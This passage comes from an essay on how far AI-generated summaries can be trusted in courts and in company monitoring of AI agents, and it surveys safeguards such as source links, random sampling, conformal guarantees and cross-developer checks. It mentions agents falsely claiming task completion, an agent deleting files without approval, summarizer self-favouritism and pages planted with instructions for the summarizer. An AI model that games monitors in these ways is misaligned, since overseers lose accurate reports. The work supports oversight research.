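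Zhong and colleagues address this by telling their monitors not to take the agent's claims at face value and to evaluate what the code does. Tian and colleagues went further when they measured whether agents had completed a task. Instead of relying on an agent's declaration that it was done, they used a program to check the computer itself, for instance by querying whether the firewall was off. This works when success leaves a trace that software can test. It would not have caught the agent in the server log, which did free the space before the deadline.

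Having a different model write the report removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves others. Some models favour their own developer's products, and Betley and colleagues warn that even subtle favouritism would undermine the use of models as monitors. In Anthropic's system, Claude summarizes interactions with Claude. This probably matters more for detecting misbehaviour by Claude than by users.

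### Summaries in court

Judges have long relied on summaries written by other people, such as memos from their law clerks. Courts are now deciding how much of this work a language model may do, and their rules differ on whether summarizing evidence is a supporting task or part of judging.

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federal judges, published new guidelines on 20 October 2026. The first edition, *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), began with a preamble against delegating judicial decisions. The new edition encourages judges to use AI, within limits, and has an appendix with examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). Eleven courts told Canadian Lawyer that the council's principles shape how their judges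 approach generative AI.

Under the new guidelines, courts should be able to explain which AI systems they use, how they evaluated them and what safeguards apply. But individual judges usually won't have to disclose that they used an AI tool, just as they don't disclose help from clerks or translation software. A clerk's memo can also leave out the decisive fact, but a clerk works for one judge, while many judges may use the same model. If that model tends to drop the same kind of qualification, the error will recur across their cases.

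Disclosure matters because the parties to a case have read the evidence and can point out what a summary omits. They can do this only if they know that the judge is using a summary and can read it. Monitoring systems at AI companies lack this check in the cases that matter most, where summaries miss a user's misuse, because that user won't report the error as someone banned by mistake might.

Quebec's courts set stricter limits on judges' use of AI in September 2026, after a newspaper reported that a judge's decision cited cases that didn't exist. According to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026), judges there may use generative AI to find information in a specified set of sources, but not to characterize facts or to assess evidence or credibility. This is close to the distinction between extracting a single field and writing a general summary. Finding the page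 where a witness mentions a date takes little judgement, but it is hard to condense three days of testimony into a paragraph without characterizing the facts.

The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, allows more. According to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria*, court-approved tools may produce summaries and chronologies, but these do not replace reading or hearing the evidence. The rule resembles the Home Office's requirement that officials read all the evidence in an asylum claim. It is probably the best protection against omissions, provided that people follow it and that the summary doesn't shape how they read the evidence afterwards.

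A judge can follow such a rule because the evidence in most cases is short enough for one person to read. The company with a million records can't, because its reviewers will read only a small fraction of the originals. If the summaries alone determine which originals they read, an omission in a summary also makes it less likely that anyone will open the record.

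## Safeguards that have been tried, and what each can catch

Reviewers who can't read every record need another way to find out where the summaries are wrong. Researchers and companies have tried safeguards ranging from simple links to statistical guarantees. Most address only one or two of the four tests.

### Links from each claim to its source

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer the most familiar safeguard, a link from a claim to its source passage. This addresses the no-addition test because a reader can follow the link to check whether the passage supports the claim.

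Linking claims to source passages only works if the links are right. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites studies in which chatbots misrepresented or invented sources. Evaluators in *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of such links for analysts, noted cases where the linked passage did not contain the claim.

Readers also have to use the links, and few do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 Americans, who clicked a cited source in only about 1% of their visits to AI Overviews. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates of any chatbot tested, about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking one. A reviewer whose job is to check would presumably use the links more often. Putting the evidence next to the claim, for instance under a button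 that unfolds it, can make people more likely to look at it.

But even a reviewer who follows every link will not find an omission that way. Version A of the server log summary could link to lines 1, 6, 8 and 9, and each line would support the claim it was cited for. A link that opens the whole log at line 6 is better than one that shows only line 6, because the reader may notice line 5 just above it.

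### Reading a random sample of raw records

Random sampling can expose omissions, because someone reads the sampled records whether or not their summaries look suspicious. It addresses the fair-coverage test, and also the same-decision test if one person decides from the record and another from the summary. The sample has to include records whose summaries look harmless, unlike the sample that Sumers and colleagues describe.

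Suppose reviewers check the summaries of 60 harmful records and find nothing wrong. If summaries of such records fail at a rate p, the chance that n independent checks all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% confidence level, makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 60 clean checks put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/60, or 5%, so the summarizer could still be failing on one harmful record in 20. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 clean checks. A single failure among the original 60 would raise the limit to nearly 8%.

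Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarizing such trials, warns that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. This is also a concern with summaries. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians compared medical summaries with their sources and highlighted important content that was missing. Working unaided, they found only 50.4% of the omissions, although GPT-5 had decided what counted as an omission and the clinicians may sometimes have disagreed. If reviewers notice only half of the bad summaries, 60 clean checks are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

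The limit is also looser for any particular kind of misuse. If the 60 records cover six kinds, with ten of each, a clean result leaves room for a failure rate of about 26% on any one of them. (The exact formula is better here, since 3/n is a poor approximation below about 30 checks.)

Most of the work is in finding harmful records to check. If 100 records per million are harmful, a random sample would need about 600,000 records to include 60 harmful ones. Red-team cases take much less work to obtain, but the limit then applies only to misuse that resembles them.

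### Guaranteeing a share of the important sentences

Conformal summarization puts a number on omissions, and so addresses the fair-coverage test. It builds on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's rough scores into an error rate that the user can choose. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, use it to produce extractive summaries:

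1. People or a program mark the important sentences in about 100 documents, the calibration set.
2. A language model scores every sentence for importance from 0 to 1, without seeing the marks.
3. For each of these documents, software finds the highest cut-off that would still keep a chosen share of the important sentences, such as 80%.
4. The software sorts the 100 cut-offs. If the user accepts a failure rate of 10%, it picks the tenth lowest.
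5. From each new document, it keeps every sentence that scores at or above this cut-off.

To see why this works, imagine working out the ideal cut-off for the new document too. If that document is exchangeable with the other 100, meaning that the order in which they all arrived carries no information, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. The summary keeps too little only if the new cut-off is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10/101. In general, for n calibration documents, an accepted failure rate α and a required share β,

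1 − α ≤ P(summary keeps at least β of the important sentences) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 100 documents and a failure rate of 10%, the probability is between 90% and 91%. Kuwahara and colleagues found that 50 calibration documents gave comparable results.

The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, but poor scores make the summaries longer. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the best scorers, when the goal was to keep 80% of the important sentences in 80% of documents.

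| Text | Sentences marked important | Sentences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls | 10% | 63% |
| Customer service conversations | 27% | 51% |
| News stories | 10% | 74% |
| Parts of scientific papers | 6% | 59% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 81% | 86% |

Most readers would call these abridgements rather than summaries. A second model can condense the kept sentences further, but the guarantee doesn't cover that model's rewording.

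Whoever marks the calibration documents decides what counts as "important". Kuwahara and colleagues treat this as an advantage, since a doctor and a hospital administrator could each mark the same records and get summaries suited to their own work. Exchangeability is harder to meet in monitoring, where users change their behaviour and new kinds of misuse appear. The guarantee is also an average over documents. If one log in 100 records a violation, the summarizer could drop the violation every time and still meet a 90% target.

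Bedi and colleagues extend the idea to summaries in a model's own words. Their tool, CARE, leaves the summary unchanged but flags summary sentences that the source may not support and source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. It addresses both the no-addition and the fair-coverage tests. CARE flagged 73 of 83 unsupported sentences that clinicians had identified.

Omissions were harder to catch, and CARE had to flag 62% to 72% of the sentences in long hospital records and research papers to leave no more than 15% of omissions unflagged on average. In the trial with three clinicians, CARE's flags and the clinicians' own highlights together covered 79.0% of omissions, and a review still took about 11 minutes. The 79.0% includes flagged omissions even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3%, an increase that could be due to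 chance, and an automated check suggested that the edited summaries improved about equally with and without the flags.

### Scoring sources by how they agree

A summary of several web pages can pass the no-addition test and still be false because one of the pages is false. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) proposes a method called Truthful Text Summarization, which tries to remove unreliable pages before the final summary. This method comes closest to the fair-coverage test, since it stops one page from getting more weight than the others justify.

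The method splits the pages at random into two groups. A model summarizes each group and breaks the summary into single claims, which serve to judge the pages in the other group, so no page influences the claims used to judge it. For every claim, a model determines whether a page supports it, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The score for a pair of pages is

score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on two different claims

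averaged over many claims. Suppose half the claims are true, and two careful pages are each right about 95% of them. They agree on about 90% of claims. If the software compares one page's position on one claim with the other's position on a different claim, they match about 50% of the time by chance, so the score is 0.4. A page that contradicts everything matches a careful page about half the time in both comparisons and scores 0. Counting agreement alone would reward a group of such pages for agreeing with one another.

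Jiang and colleagues tested this on questions that each came with four reliable pages, one thin but correct page, one deceptive page and one page containing instructions aimed at the summarizer. With an ordinary summary, 25.1% of answers were correct. Keeping only the claims that most pages supported raised this to 38.6%. The new method raised it to 72.3% and cost about $0.07 per question.

The researchers had a model write the pages for this test, and only a minority were unreliable. The theory also assumes that errors on different pages are independent. If four sites copy the same mistaken press release, they look like four reliable sources, and the method may remove the one site that got it right. The score also shrinks when nearly all the claims are true. If 99% are true, the two careful pages in the example score only about 0.016, below the fixed cut-off of 0.06 used in the main experiments.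 The method would be a poor choice for summarizing opinions, where disagreeing with the majority is not an error.

### Keeping the source's judgement

A summary that tones down its source can fail the fair-coverage test, as with the editorial about the border law. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) gives another example, in which a journalist quoted campaign groups' harsh criticism of an American climate plan. "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is accurate, but a reader would not learn how strongly the groups condemned it or that the journalist chose to quote their words.

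Liscio and colleagues trained a small model on news articles in which people had marked the morally charged words. The small model lists such words in a new article, and a larger model writes a summary that keeps as many of them as it can. Eight media experts rated how well summaries preserved the moral framing of 24 articles, giving these summaries an average of 3.96 out of 5 and ordinary ones 2.83. The gain was smaller among crowd workers, who rated individual passages from 60 articles (3.40 against 3.15).

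Summaries that keep the source's frame contained about three times as many direct quotations as ordinary ones, and software can check those quotations against the source. The method needs articles that people have marked by hand, and it doesn't address missing facts. It can also repeat a source's stereotypes, so Liscio and colleagues suggest showing readers a neutralized summary alongside the one that keeps the frame.

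### Summarizers from different developers

Running a second developer's model on the same record addresses the independence test. It may also expose additions and omissions, but only where the two models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often they do. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one short text supports, contradicts or leaves open another, which is close to what a checker does in the no-addition test. If k is the number of models and φ the average correlation between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

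k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 between their errors are equivalent to 2.18 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these items are ambiguous, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a few of the "errors" may be defensible.

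Suppose two summarizers each omit a certain kind of fact from 20% of records. Both would omit it from 4% if their omissions were independent, but from about 10% with the correlation that Kohli found. More accurate models may not reduce this overlap, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated. Confidence also doesn't reliably show whether a shared answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small comparison in which GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence.

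Using a model from a second developer is still worthwhile in some cases. Models from different developers are unlikely to share a bias towards their own developers. Merging two developers' summaries of company filings reduced decision flips, though checking their disagreements against the source helped more. A disagreement between summaries is therefore a good reason to check the source, but it is only weak evidence that nothing is missing when they agree.

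### Instructions to be neutral

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes almost no effort and could in principle help with any of the four tests, but the results are mixed. Asking for accuracy made several models overgeneralize more, and asking for fairness barely changed how well summaries preserved attitudes. When Kuwahara and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to keep a given share of the important information, and showed it ten examples, it kept that share in only 55% to 70% of summaries. In Jiang and colleagues' test, telling a model to include only claims supported by most pages raised the accuracy of answers from 25.1% to just 27.5%.

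An instruction to preserve an article's moral framing did better with experts, who rated the summaries 3.46 out of 5, but crowd workers noticed no clear improvement. It also led the model to add moral language to neutral passages. Such additions were the subject of 14.3% of the experts' comments on these summaries, compared with 2.6% for ordinary ones. As with the medical notes and the company filings, telling the model what to keep works better than asking for a general quality.

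### Combining safeguards for a stated purpose

Suppose the company from the server log example wants to know which agents should lose permission to delete files. It could combine several of these safeguards:

1. Before running the summarizer, a reviewer writes down the decision and the facts that could change it. Here these include any rule the agent read, any approval it requested, what it did without an answer, and what was lost.
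2. Software deletes the name of the agent's developer from the log, and models from two developers summarize it with this list in their prompts. Where the summaries differ, the reviewer opens the log.
3. The reviewer sees each claim beside the log lines that support it, along with the lines just before and after.
4. Every month, one person reads 60 logs drawn at random from those whose summaries look harmless and makes a decision about each. A colleague decides from the summaries alone, and they compare results.
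5. The company also plants test logs with known violations and reports the failures separately for each kind, with the limit from the rule of three.

In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested something like the first step on meeting summaries. Before choosing facts, the model answered nine questions about the reader's goals, knowledge and responsibilities. Poor fit with the reader's goals fell from 3 to 2 on a five-point severity scale, though a language model did the scoring. The model also had to answer the questions from a description of the reader, whereas a reviewer who knows the purpose can answer them directly.

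The fourth step takes the most time. One person needs a full working week to read 60 logs of 10,000 words each. But it is the only step likely to find a fact that nobody thought to put on the list. If the reviewer finds that accountants in the sampled logs keep discovering losses before the agents do, the reviewer can add that to the list. The reviewer can also use the sample to correct the company's estimate of how many agents broke a rule.

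If the company later asks whether its operators set unreasonable deadlines, it will need a new list and new decisions on the sampled logs.
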